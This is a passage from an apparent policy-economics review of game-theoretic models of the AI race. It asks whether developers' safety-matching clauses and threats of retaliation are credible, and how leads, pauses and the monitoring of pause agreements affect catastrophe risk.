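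The result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than ignorance. The models differ in what a developer can do with the knowledge. In a race decided by a single choice, a developer that learns its rival is close can only cut its own safety. In a race that continues, it can respond when it sees the rival speed up, and the prospect of that response can keep both at a safe pace. Matching clauses operate in this second kind of race.

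### Capabilities and safeguards are separate disclosures

A developer can reveal its models' capabilities without revealing their safeguards, and vice versa. Applying Anthropic's lead term requires information only about rivals' capabilities. Applying its parity term or OpenAI's April 2025 clause also requires information about rivals' safeguards, which the models discussed here barely cover.

| Model | Rivals' capabilities | Rivals' safeguards |
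|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Hidden from all, known only to each team, or public | Never observed, only worked out from the incentives |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same three cases | Never observed, only worked out from the incentives |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Visible after the deployment lag | None of a firm's own, only one threshold that both firms know |

The finding that disclosure can be dangerous is therefore about capabilities and isn't evidence against publishing safeguards. Fudenberg and Koh's finding in favour of transparency is also about capabilities, and it holds because a firm in their model can restrain only its speed. If a rival stops pacing itself, others can tell from its more capable model, but they might not be able to tell from the model's capabilities that the rival has stopped screening requests for help with biological weapons or is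 guarding its model weights less carefully.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer, because its players responded to whether their opponent had just acted safely. But the three versions of the game differed only in how high the risk could go, so the experiment can't show whether people would have played more safely if they had seen less or more of each other. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and monitoring among the extensions still to be studied.

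In the previous section's example, where the leader has a gap of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the laggard keeps full safety only if it thinks the leader is more than 75% likely to match a cut. A leader that matches every cut it notices must therefore notice more than 75% of cuts to keep the laggard at full safety. With a gap of only 0.05, it must notice more than 95%.

A leader that can't see the laggard's safeguards may also respond to a cut that never happened. Suppose it can either keep full safety or fully match a suspected cut to just under 0.8. If it keeps full safety, it gets 1 if the suspicion is wrong, but loses the race and gets 0.4 if the suspicion is right. Matching gives it 0.8 either way. The leader therefore prefers to match if it thinks the chance of a cut is above one third, or above about 10% when the gap is 0.05. If the laggard was in fact keeping full safety, matching raises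 the probability of disaster from 0 to 20% in the first case and to 5% in the second.

Publishing safeguards has a drawback in this model, because a laggard must know both the leader's safety level and the capability gap to overtake without taking more risk than necessary. A laggard that has to guess may cut safety too little and lose, or cut it more than necessary and win with a more dangerous system. Nobody has solved a version of the race in which teams can see each other's safeguards but not each other's capabilities, so it isn't known which effect would be larger.

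## Whether the leader would carry out its threat

A matching clause restrains a laggard only if the laggard expects the leader to act on it. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, restraint required a 75% chance of a response, but that figure doesn't show whether the leader would want to respond. A leader that can probably win with its safeguards in place may prefer to keep them, and a laggard that knows this can drop its own.

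A model by Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, can be used to check whether the leader would carry out its threat. In the model, two states must decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant tasks.

### Pausing or racing

Each state chooses once whether to pause or race. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its safety level is 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win. If both pause, the leader is still more likely to win, and the winner's system is safe.

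When both states behave alike, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ ÷ σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty. At an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader's chance is 73% with a gap of 0.1 and 88% with a gap of 0.2. Racing alone shifts the gap by 0.15 in a state's favor. If a laggard that is 0.2 behind races alone, it is effectively 0.05 behind, and its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%.

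Safe wins have the same values as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be greater than 1. At full enmity, a rival's safe win is therefore worth 0, compared with −*C* for a catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys covered advanced AI in general and did not measure how much risk racing adds, so the 15% for racing and the 0% for pausing are both rough assumptions.

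### Four cost thresholds

Suppose the leader has a gap of 0.1 and the laggard pauses. If the leader also pauses, its expected payoff is 0.731, the same as its chance of winning. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 0.924, but a win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average, where *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. The two choices are equally good when 0.924 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.731, so *C* is 0.39. If *C* is higher than that, the leader pauses.

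The same comparison for each state, against a rival that pauses and a rival that races, gives four thresholds. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both behave alike, *W* be enmity, *s* be the safety level of a racing state, and *B* be (1 − *s*) ÷ σ. A state pauses if *C* is at least

- (*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *r* − 1, when its rival pauses
- (*s* × *W* ÷ (1 − *s*)) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *r* − 1, when its rival races.

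At full enmity and an uncertainty of 0.1, these simplify to about 5.18*r* − 1 and 19.73*r* − 1. Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds as curves, so the values below are calculated from their formulas.

| Gap | Rival's choice | Leader pauses if *C* is above | Laggard pauses if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pauses | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0 | Races | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Pauses | 0.39 | 2.79 |
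| 0.1 | Races | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Pauses | Always pauses | 3.56 |
| 0.2 | Races | 1.35 | 16.4 |

As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Both are less willing to pause when their rival races, because pausing then gives up more of their chance of winning and removes only part of the danger.

### Four possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to identify four "worlds", each with its own stable outcome:

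- **Both race** ("Preemption"). At least the laggard would race even against a rival that paused, and the leader does better by racing too.
- **Leader pauses, laggard races** ("Subversion"). The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard takes advantage.
- **Trust needed** ("Trust"). Each state would pause if the other did and race if the other did, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.
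- **Both pause** ("Safe Harmony"). A catastrophe would cost so much that racing is never worthwhile.

| Outcome | *C* at gap 0.1 | *C* at gap 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 2.79 | Below 1.35 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Trust needed | 2.79 to 4.3 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 4.3 | Above 3.56 |

The third outcome is the stag hunt that a promise to match creates between equal developers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race between the United States and China is already a stag hunt, because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a stag hunt arises only when the gap between developers is fairly small and the harm from a catastrophe is high.

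### Adding a matching clause

Roussel and colleagues don't include matching clauses. The following calculation adds one, with full enmity, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a catastrophe cost of 2. The leader starts by pausing and promises to race if the laggard does. The leader can respond before the race is decided.

| Choices | Leader, gap 0.1 | Laggard, gap 0.1 | Leader, gap 0.2 | Laggard, gap 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
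| Both pause | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Only the laggard races | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Only the leader races | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Both race | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

At a gap of 0.2, the laggard gets 0.12 by pausing. Racing gets it 0.21 if the leader keeps pausing and −0.20 if the leader races in reply, so it would pause if it believed the leader's threat to race. But once the laggard has started to race, the leader gets 0.51 by continuing to pause and only 0.45 by racing, so its threat is not credible.

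The leader holds back because it still has a 62% chance of winning safely. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 88%, but every win would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. It would also raise the overall probability of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%.

If the laggard races at a gap of 0.1, the leader's chance of winning falls to 38%. The leader then gets 0.19 by pausing and 0.32 by racing, so it would carry out the threat. The laggard would get −0.07 instead of the 0.27 from mutual restraint, so it pauses. Without the clause, both states would race at this gap, because the laggard does better by racing whatever the leader does. The clause helps by letting the leader wait for evidence that the laggard is racing.

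The laggard's matching clause has the opposite weakness. Its threat to race is credible at both gaps, since it would keep pausing against a racing leader only if *C* were above 13, but its promise to pause is not credible, because it gains by racing alone. The leader can be trusted to pause for as long as the laggard does, and the only doubt is what it would do once the laggard stopped pausing.

### How far ahead is too far

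The thresholds imply that the leader's threat is credible whenever it is needed if the gap is below about 0.13. If the gap is above about 0.29, the leader never races in reply, however little it minds a catastrophe. Between those values, whether the leader would carry out its threat depends on *C*.

| Cost of catastrophe | Laggard gains by racing alone at gaps above | Leader would race in reply at gaps up to |
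|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any gap | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3.5 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 5 | Never gains | 0.08 |

The clause is useful only when the leader's lead is between the two gaps in each row. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2, that range is 0.03 to 0.17. At a loss of 3, the range nearly disappears, and at 3.5 the laggard is tempted only when the leader is too far ahead to respond. Greater fear of catastrophe makes the laggard more careful but also makes the leader less willing to retaliate.

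In the earlier example, where full precautions take 35 weeks longer than none, a gap of 0.17 is a lead of six weeks. A leader that was seven weeks ahead and valued a catastrophe at −2 would not carry out its threat. A larger role for luck in the race has a similar effect on the threat but also makes it less necessary. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, a laggard that values a catastrophe at −2 pauses at gaps of both 0.1 and 0.2 without a clause.

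A threat that the leader would rather not carry out may still work if the laggard isn't sure of the leader's preference. At a gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, the laggard pauses if it thinks the chance of a response is above about 22%. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice, which could make the laggard doubt that the leader would hold back, though those players risked only their own winnings.

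### A smaller response

The leader has only two choices in the model, and Roussel and colleagues suggest adding one in between. Suppose the leader can respond to a racing laggard by lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.95. At a gap of 0.2 and a catastrophe cost of 2, the leader's calculated payoff is then 0.54, compared with 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing outright. The laggard gets 0.07, less than the 0.12 it would get from mutual restraint. The small cut is therefore a credible threat, unlike a full cut, and it still deters the laggard.

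It would also satisfy OpenAI's April 2025 clause. That clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, so exactly matching the laggard's 0.85 would not be enough.

A small response from the leader can fail to deter small cuts by the laggard. If the laggard can also choose its safety level freely and lowers it to 0.9, the leader's best reply is to cut its own by less than 0.01. The laggard then gets about 0.17, so it benefits from cutting after all. The same problem arises in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader would prefer a tiny cut to a full match.

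### Why the models disagree about the gap

Under the gap-over-enmity rule, a wider gap steadily reduces the laggard's temptation to zero. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap means a catastrophe must be worse to make the laggard pause. The results differ because, in their model, racing carries a fixed 15% risk and the better-placed state doesn't always win.

The next table gives the laggard's gain from cutting safety first while the leader keeps full safety, with the assumptions changed separately. It uses full enmity and a catastrophe cost of 2, which together are equivalent to an enmity of one third in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The second column uses their assumptions, and the last column uses those of Roussel and colleagues. All values are calculated, with an uncertainty of 0.1 where luck plays a part.

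| Gap | Certain winner, any size of cut | Certain winner, fixed cut | Luck, any size of cut | Luck, fixed cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.04 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | None | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | None | None | 0.03 | 0.02 |

When the winner is certain and a team can choose any safety level, a laggard has to reduce its safety by the size of the gap to overtake the leader. A laggard that is 0.02 behind needs to accept only a 2% risk, so it has a lot to gain. One that is 0.4 behind would have to accept a 40% risk, so it gives up.

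With a fixed cut, the laggard takes a 15% risk whatever the gap, and gains exactly 0.15 on the leader. If the developer that is ahead is certain to win, this gain is enough for the laggard to win from a gap of 0.1 but does not help at a gap of 0.2.

Because luck affects who wins, racing can benefit a laggard even if it stays behind the leader. At a catastrophe cost of 2, a win while racing is worth 0.55 instead of 1, so racing is worthwhile if it multiplies the laggard's chance of winning by more than about 1.8. For a laggard that is 0.02 behind, racing raises the chance from 45% to 79%, which is not quite enough. For a laggard that is 0.2 behind, racing more than triples the chance, so it is worthwhile. Racing can never multiply the chance by more than about 4.5, so no laggard races against a pausing leader at a catastrophe cost above about 4.2.

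The disagreement is therefore greatest for close rivals. At a gap of 0.4, the laggard in the last column can still gain by racing, but only 0.02, so a small extra expense would cancel the gain.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* agrees more with the gap-over-enmity rule about distant laggards, which it finds hold back. But its results for highly hostile rivals are closer to those of Roussel and colleagues, because a capable laggard can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also finds that the gap has no simple effect. In its model, a leader shares some technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being first are high, this deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

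If the leader would not carry out its threat, it could offer a reward instead. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the laggard gains 0.09 by racing, while the leader loses 0.37. The leader could offer the laggard something worth a little more than 0.09 to keep pausing and still be much better off than if the laggard raced.

### Whether retaliation adds to the danger

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader hesitates to retaliate because its own racing adds to the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, makes a different assumption. It concerns two countries that each develop AI at a baseline or an accelerated rate until one builds artificial general intelligence, which can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

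The first country to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. When only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, it is a coordination game in which both mutual acceleration and mutual restraint are stable.

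For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, a developer gains 2.4 by accelerating alone. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1, and a coordination game if it is 3.

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries, so their report has no result about leaders and laggards. They list unequal payoffs as a possible extension, since one country might gain more from being first or be better able to push the risks onto others. They also leave out countries that move at different times and races that include private firms. If the countries choose repeatedly, permanent retaliation can sustain restraint, but the countries are still identical.

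Their model becomes unequal if it uses the odds above for a gap of 0.2, with *A* set to 1 and *B* to 0. Accelerating alone is then calculated to raise the laggard's chance of winning by 0.26 and the leader's by 0.09. If *c* is between those numbers, only the laggard has an incentive to accelerate alone. If it does, the leader can raise its own chance from 62% back to 88% by accelerating too, and loses nothing more by doing so, because both countries already bear *c*. The leader's threat is therefore credible at any gap.

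Whether a leader would carry out its threat depends on whether its own racing makes a catastrophe more likely once a rival is racing. The RAND report assumes that it doesn't, although Abraham and colleagues recognise that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. The assumption is hard to defend for a matching clause, because a leader that keeps its safeguards and wins avoids the risk of dropping them.

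In Tan's (2026) model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the system is equally likely to cause a disaster whoever deploys it, and the disaster harms both sides equally. The risk of disaster therefore doesn't affect whether a side would rather deploy first or let the other do so. Suppose deployment costs 1, the system is equally likely to be safe or to cause a disaster, a safe system is worth 5 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other side, and a disaster does 10 of harm to each side. The first to deploy can expect −3.5 and the other −5, so each side would rather be first, even though both expect to lose.

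Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that suffers a first strike can strike back. Once one side has deployed a decisive system, the other cannot credibly retaliate. This matters for clauses that take effect only after a rival's release. In Tan's model, more research time makes the system safer, but the size of a disaster still doesn't affect a side's choice, because a side that holds back while its rival deploys faces the same risk and gets none of the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses may still win safely, so the size of the disaster does affect its choice.

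Tan also considers a developer that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Such a developer has an extra reason to go first, which grows stronger the more harm a disaster would do. A leader that believes this would be quicker to carry out a threat to race. According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their companies' part in the race this way.

### When the leader would rather race

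In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each state is always better off if both pause than if both race, because its odds of winning are the same and the risk is lower. That result depends on what a pause means. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody wins. A leader that expects to win may then prefer that both race.

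Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1, a disaster −9 and a pause 0. A developer that builds alone gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 10%. If both build and the leader wins 88% of the time, the leader prefers a race to a mutual pause when the chance of disaster is below about 8% (calculated from the essay's set-up). The laggard always prefers the pause, but below that level its threat to race in reply does not restrain the leader.

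Anthropic's terms describe a delay until safeguards are ready, which is closer to the pause that Roussel and colleagues discuss. A leader that expected a delay to last indefinitely would have the incentives the essay describes.

### From states to companies

The same formulas would apply to two companies, but enmity is probably lower between two American developers than between the United States and China. If it falls from 1 to 0.7 at a gap of 0.2, the laggard pauses at a catastrophe cost of 2.19 instead of 3.56, and the leader stops retaliating at 0.65 instead of 1.35 (calculated). Lower enmity therefore means that the laggard needs less restraining, but also that the leader's threat is credible in fewer cases.

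A company may also give less weight to a catastrophe than a state does, because its shareholders can lose no more than their investment and much of the harm from, say, a large cyberattack would fall on outsiders. That would make the laggard more tempted not to match the leader's safeguards and the leader readier to retaliate, so clauses between companies might be more credible than clauses between states. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm their systems cause, which would make a catastrophe more costly to them. Liability is easier to impose on a company than on a state.

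*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the dominant outcome between the United States and China is mutual sabotage. A company that sabotaged a competitor would be breaking the law, so a leading company can retaliate only by changing its own speed and safeguards.

There are also more than two leading companies. A laggard facing a racing rival keeps pausing only if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 13, so a leader that raced in response to one careless laggard would probably lead the others to race too. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make pausing harder to sustain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds, in a model of competing firms, that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed.

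Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that commitment devices, which bind a firm to a future action, can help in some circumstances. Companies under one government could use a contract or a regulator to bind a laggard to its promise to keep its safeguards. But to make its threat credible, a leader with a wide lead would need something that forced it to drop safeguards it would rather keep, and it is hard to imagine a regulator enforcing that.

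## What happens when the leader waits and the laggard catches up

A leader that doesn't want to race in response can keep to a safe pace and let the laggard catch up. Whether this improves safety depends on what both developers do once the lead is gone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the source of the earlier result on hidden internal models, analyzes this case for two firms that care only about profit.

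### Speed, safety and profit

The set-up is the same as the earlier one for hidden models. Both firms risk disaster once either passes the safety threshold, the limit of what current safety research can handle. Speeds run from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and the threshold rises at a steady rate *g* below 1. The risk can grow with the leader's distance above the threshold, and a firm that pauses above it stays in danger until the threshold catches up.

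A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Development costs nothing. The firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to others, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they counted it.

The risk depends only on the firm in front, so a laggard does not change it by racing or slowing down. Tan's argument that a shared disaster does not affect a developer's choice therefore holds here for the laggard but not for the leader, which can lower the risk by slowing down.

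### How pacing works

The model has two main patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which the paper calls pacing, the firms follow three rules:

- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- The leader stops at a distance above the threshold that it chooses for itself, and waits for the threshold or the laggard to reach it. If it is already on the threshold, it moves at the threshold's speed.
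- Once the firms are level on the threshold, both keep to its speed. If they are level but slightly above it, both pause until it arrives.

The leader gives up its lead in return for safe growth after the tie. The laggard races because that brings the tie sooner, and because the leader would have less reason to wait if the laggard moved slowly. After the tie, neither firm gains by pulling ahead, because the other would then race to catch up.

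These rules do not always lead to pacing. If the threshold is far below the leader, waiting means a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader races forever. In another of the paper's examples, where safety moves at nine tenths of full speed, the leader does best to race briefly and then pause. The laggard catches up with the leader before the threshold does, and the two firms wait together.

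### The two cutoffs

The effective risk determines which pattern is stable. It is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has when the risk varies with distance.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half speed (*g* = 0.5), as in the paper's main example. If two evenly matched firms race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at half that rate. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to growth, so it is better for both firms if the effective risk is below 0.5. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − *g*) × (α − β).

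The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whether or not the leader slows down. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so the leader weighs the risk only against the growth it would lose by slowing down. Going from full speed to half speed reduces its growth by half of 2, which is 1. When the effective risk is above 1, or (1 − *g*) × α in general, even a leader that expects no cooperation gains by slowing down for a while.

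| Effective risk | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold moved at nine tenths of full speed, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that kept to it would give up little growth. When the risk grows with distance, more patient firms are more willing to pace, since they give more weight to the dangerous later part of a race.

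### What the leader gets for waiting

The main example has an effective risk of 0.9, so racing and pacing are both possible. Firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. The model's unit of time has no fixed length, but if it is ten years, that rate is 30% a year, the cutoffs are annual risks of 5% and 10%, and the example's risk is 9% a year.

The leader starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, which on this reading is one year of full-speed progress. If it stays on the threshold by moving at half speed while the laggard races, the laggard catches up after two years.

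If the laggard keeps racing after catching up, the leader has to race too. Waiting first is worth 0.3396 to the leader, or about 3.40 years of its current profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, or about 3.45 years. The difference is 1.5%, which is enough to make a profit-seeking leader race from the start.

By the paper's formulas, the two years of waiting contribute about 0.150 whether the firms race or pace afterward. Racing after that adds 0.189, for a total of about 0.340. If both firms pace after the tie instead, the later years add 0.220, for a total of 0.370, and waiting is clearly better than racing.

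The next table calculates the same three payoffs at other levels of risk, with the lead still at 0.1.

| Effective risk | Leader races at once | Leader waits, then both race | Leader waits, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.361 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At a risk of 0.6, two evenly matched firms could sustain pacing, but this leader would still rather race than wait for the laggard to catch up. At a risk of 1.2, the leader waits even if it expects a race once the laggard has caught up.

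At a risk of 0.9, the leader should wait if it thinks the chance that both firms will pace after the tie is above a calculated threshold of about 17%. That threshold is low, but it rises quickly with the size of the lead. The calculated values below use the ten-year unit and assume that the leader either waits at once or never does.

| Lead, in full-speed progress | Time for the laggard to draw level | Lowest annual risk at which waiting can pay | Chance of pacing needed at 9% risk |
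|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 6.1% | 7% |
| 1 year | 2 years | 7.0% | 17% |
| 2 years | 4 years | 8.3% | 48% |
| 4 years | 8 years | 9.5% | Waiting never pays |

A leader with a wide lead is therefore the least willing to wait, because it must give up more profit for longer before the safe period of joint pacing begins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wide lead makes the leader more careful, because it only has to win and can use its spare lead for precautions without giving anything up. In the model used here, the leader's profit depends on the size of its lead, so every month of waiting reduces its profit. Which model better fits a real company depends on how much the company earns from being further ahead, beyond what it earns from being first.

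### A clause that lapses at the tie

Anthropic's lead term covers only the first half of this sequence, because the duty to delay ends once the laggard gets close. The model's safe outcome requires both firms to hold back after that point.

Suppose the leader waits until its lead has halved and then races, while the laggard races throughout. At a risk of 0.9, the leader's calculated payoff is 0.342, below the 0.345 it would get by racing at once. On the ten-year reading, the clause delays the race by one year but doesn't reduce its dangers. Once the race starts, the chance of disaster is about 33% over the first five years and 80% over ten, calculated from the paper's risk formula.

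Waiting is worth more if it gives a government time to act or if safety research speeds up in the meantime. The model includes neither possibility because its threshold moves at a fixed speed.

Anthropic's parity term may take effect once a rival is close, but it requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every relevant competitor. A laggard that has just rushed to catch up is unlikely to have produced that evidence. If it had the same clause, it would need such evidence from Anthropic, and each company would be waiting for the other to show restraint first.

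*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses that standoff. In this earlier model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. When the danger is high, each wants to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because whichever stops there knows that its rival will follow. If they find out only after a delay, each prefers to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

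The outcome then depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, they rarely race forever. Faster detection can at first make the moderate case worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Detection has to be faster still before stopping first becomes safe again. A clause that requires a developer to have strong evidence about rivals before acting encourages the same kind of waiting.

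### How quickly a follower closes the gap

In the example above, a laggard at full speed is as fast as the leader was. A real laggard may depend on the leader for much of its progress, and would then slow down as it caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less progress as the gap shrinks.

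If the leader halts, the follower needs

ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

months to catch up, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. This formula treats the follower's own research as constant. When *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, and a lead of six months lasts for 12 months after a halt.

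Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and inferred the importance of diffusion from them. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion's share is 81%. These values are illustrative and were not measured from any real follower.

With two companies, how long the leader can halt before the laggard catches up depends heavily on how much the laggard learns from it. If 80% of the laggard's progress came from diffusion, a leader seven weeks ahead could halt for about 14 weeks, enough for the 13-week safeguard that earlier seemed out of reach. If diffusion instead closed 10.6% of the gap a month, as it does for Gan's follower, the same lead would last less than eight weeks, because so short a gap leaves little to copy and most of the laggard's progress comes from its own research. Both durations are calculated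 from the formula rather than observed.

A leader that slows down instead of halting stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. This requirement is low in Gan's scenario, where the follower alone would move at only 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability. The leader stays ahead if it uses about 0.9% of its computing power for capability research, but at 0.5% the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Even a slowdown that keeps the leader ahead shrinks its lead, which leaves less time for any later pause.

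### What the leader does with the time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety improves by itself while the leader waits. Safety knowledge has to come from research in Gan's model, so the value of a pause depends on how the leader uses it. The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe in his scenario.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Probability of catastrophe |
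|---|---|
| Races too | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months, moving research into safety | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months, moving all computing power to customers | 71% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The last row is surprising because the ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own systems, considered alone, from 75% to 65%. It does this by slowing the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous. But the follower then catches up, and two countries instead of one spend a long time working with highly capable systems. A pause at the start avoids this because the follower catches up at a lower, less dangerous level of capability.

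All four figures assume that the danger ends when either country reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because the winner can defend against the other's mistakes. Gan doesn't derive this assumption from the model, yet it affects the figures more than any difference between the policies does. If both countries continue to the final level, the 12-month pause with safety research lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. The assumption is doubtful for companies, since a laggard's system does not become harmless when a competitor releases a better one.

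### Why a fixed lead buys less time every month

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps adding chips and data centres. If the follower secretly restarts, it has more computing power than it had when the pause began, so it catches the paused leader sooner. Gan calls this shrinking response time the agreement's clock.

| Month of the mutual pause | Time to catch the leader after a secret restart | Monitoring needed, in expected findings a month | Agreement sustainable |
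|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The monitoring figures come from a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. Breaking out is worth no more than complying if the chance of detection in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. When there is less time to respond, inspectors must find violations faster to keep the chance at 32%, so monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 expected findings a month, so the agreement fails once the response time drops below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible from the start.

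The same effect would distort a clause that defines a lead by capability. A leader that is eight points ahead on an index at the start of a joint pause is still eight points ahead two years later, but it may have less than half as long to respond if a rival restarts. Measuring the lead by the time a rival would need to catch up would show the change.

Monitoring also fails to deter a breakout if the leader would rather keep waiting than respond. With the invented payoffs, the leader gets 1.0 by restarting after a breakout and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is credible. With the much higher risks of Gan's own scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the same cost of monitoring, the agreement is sustainable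 only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Laggards that give up

Both models assume that the laggard stays in the race. Older research on patent races, in which firms compete for an invention that only one can patent, found that it may drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can drive its rivals out. This depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader, meaning that it can become the firm with the shortest expected time to discovery. Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) also studied races in which firms respond to each other's progress and laggards become discouraged.

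Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth 10. Research costs each firm 1 a year, and neither can work faster. The leader needs three more years and the laggard needs four, so the laggard stops at once because it would spend money only to lose. If the laggard can try a new method that has a 40% chance of finishing in two years, it stays in because it would spend 2 for an expected prize of 4.

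Research costs money in this example, so a laggard saves by quitting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development has no direct cost and extra capability always brings extra profit, so a laggard never has a reason to stop. Real AI development is expensive, as in the patent models, but a developer in second place still has customers, which fits *Cooperating against Catastrophe* better. The rankings also suggest that leapfrogging is common, since first place has changed hands about every twelve weeks on average.

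If laggards do give up when they are far behind, they might start competing again as a waiting leader let the gap close. A clause that made the leader wait until its lead was small could therefore bring back the close race that the leader had escaped. The leader would be safer using its lead to take more precautions while staying far ahead.

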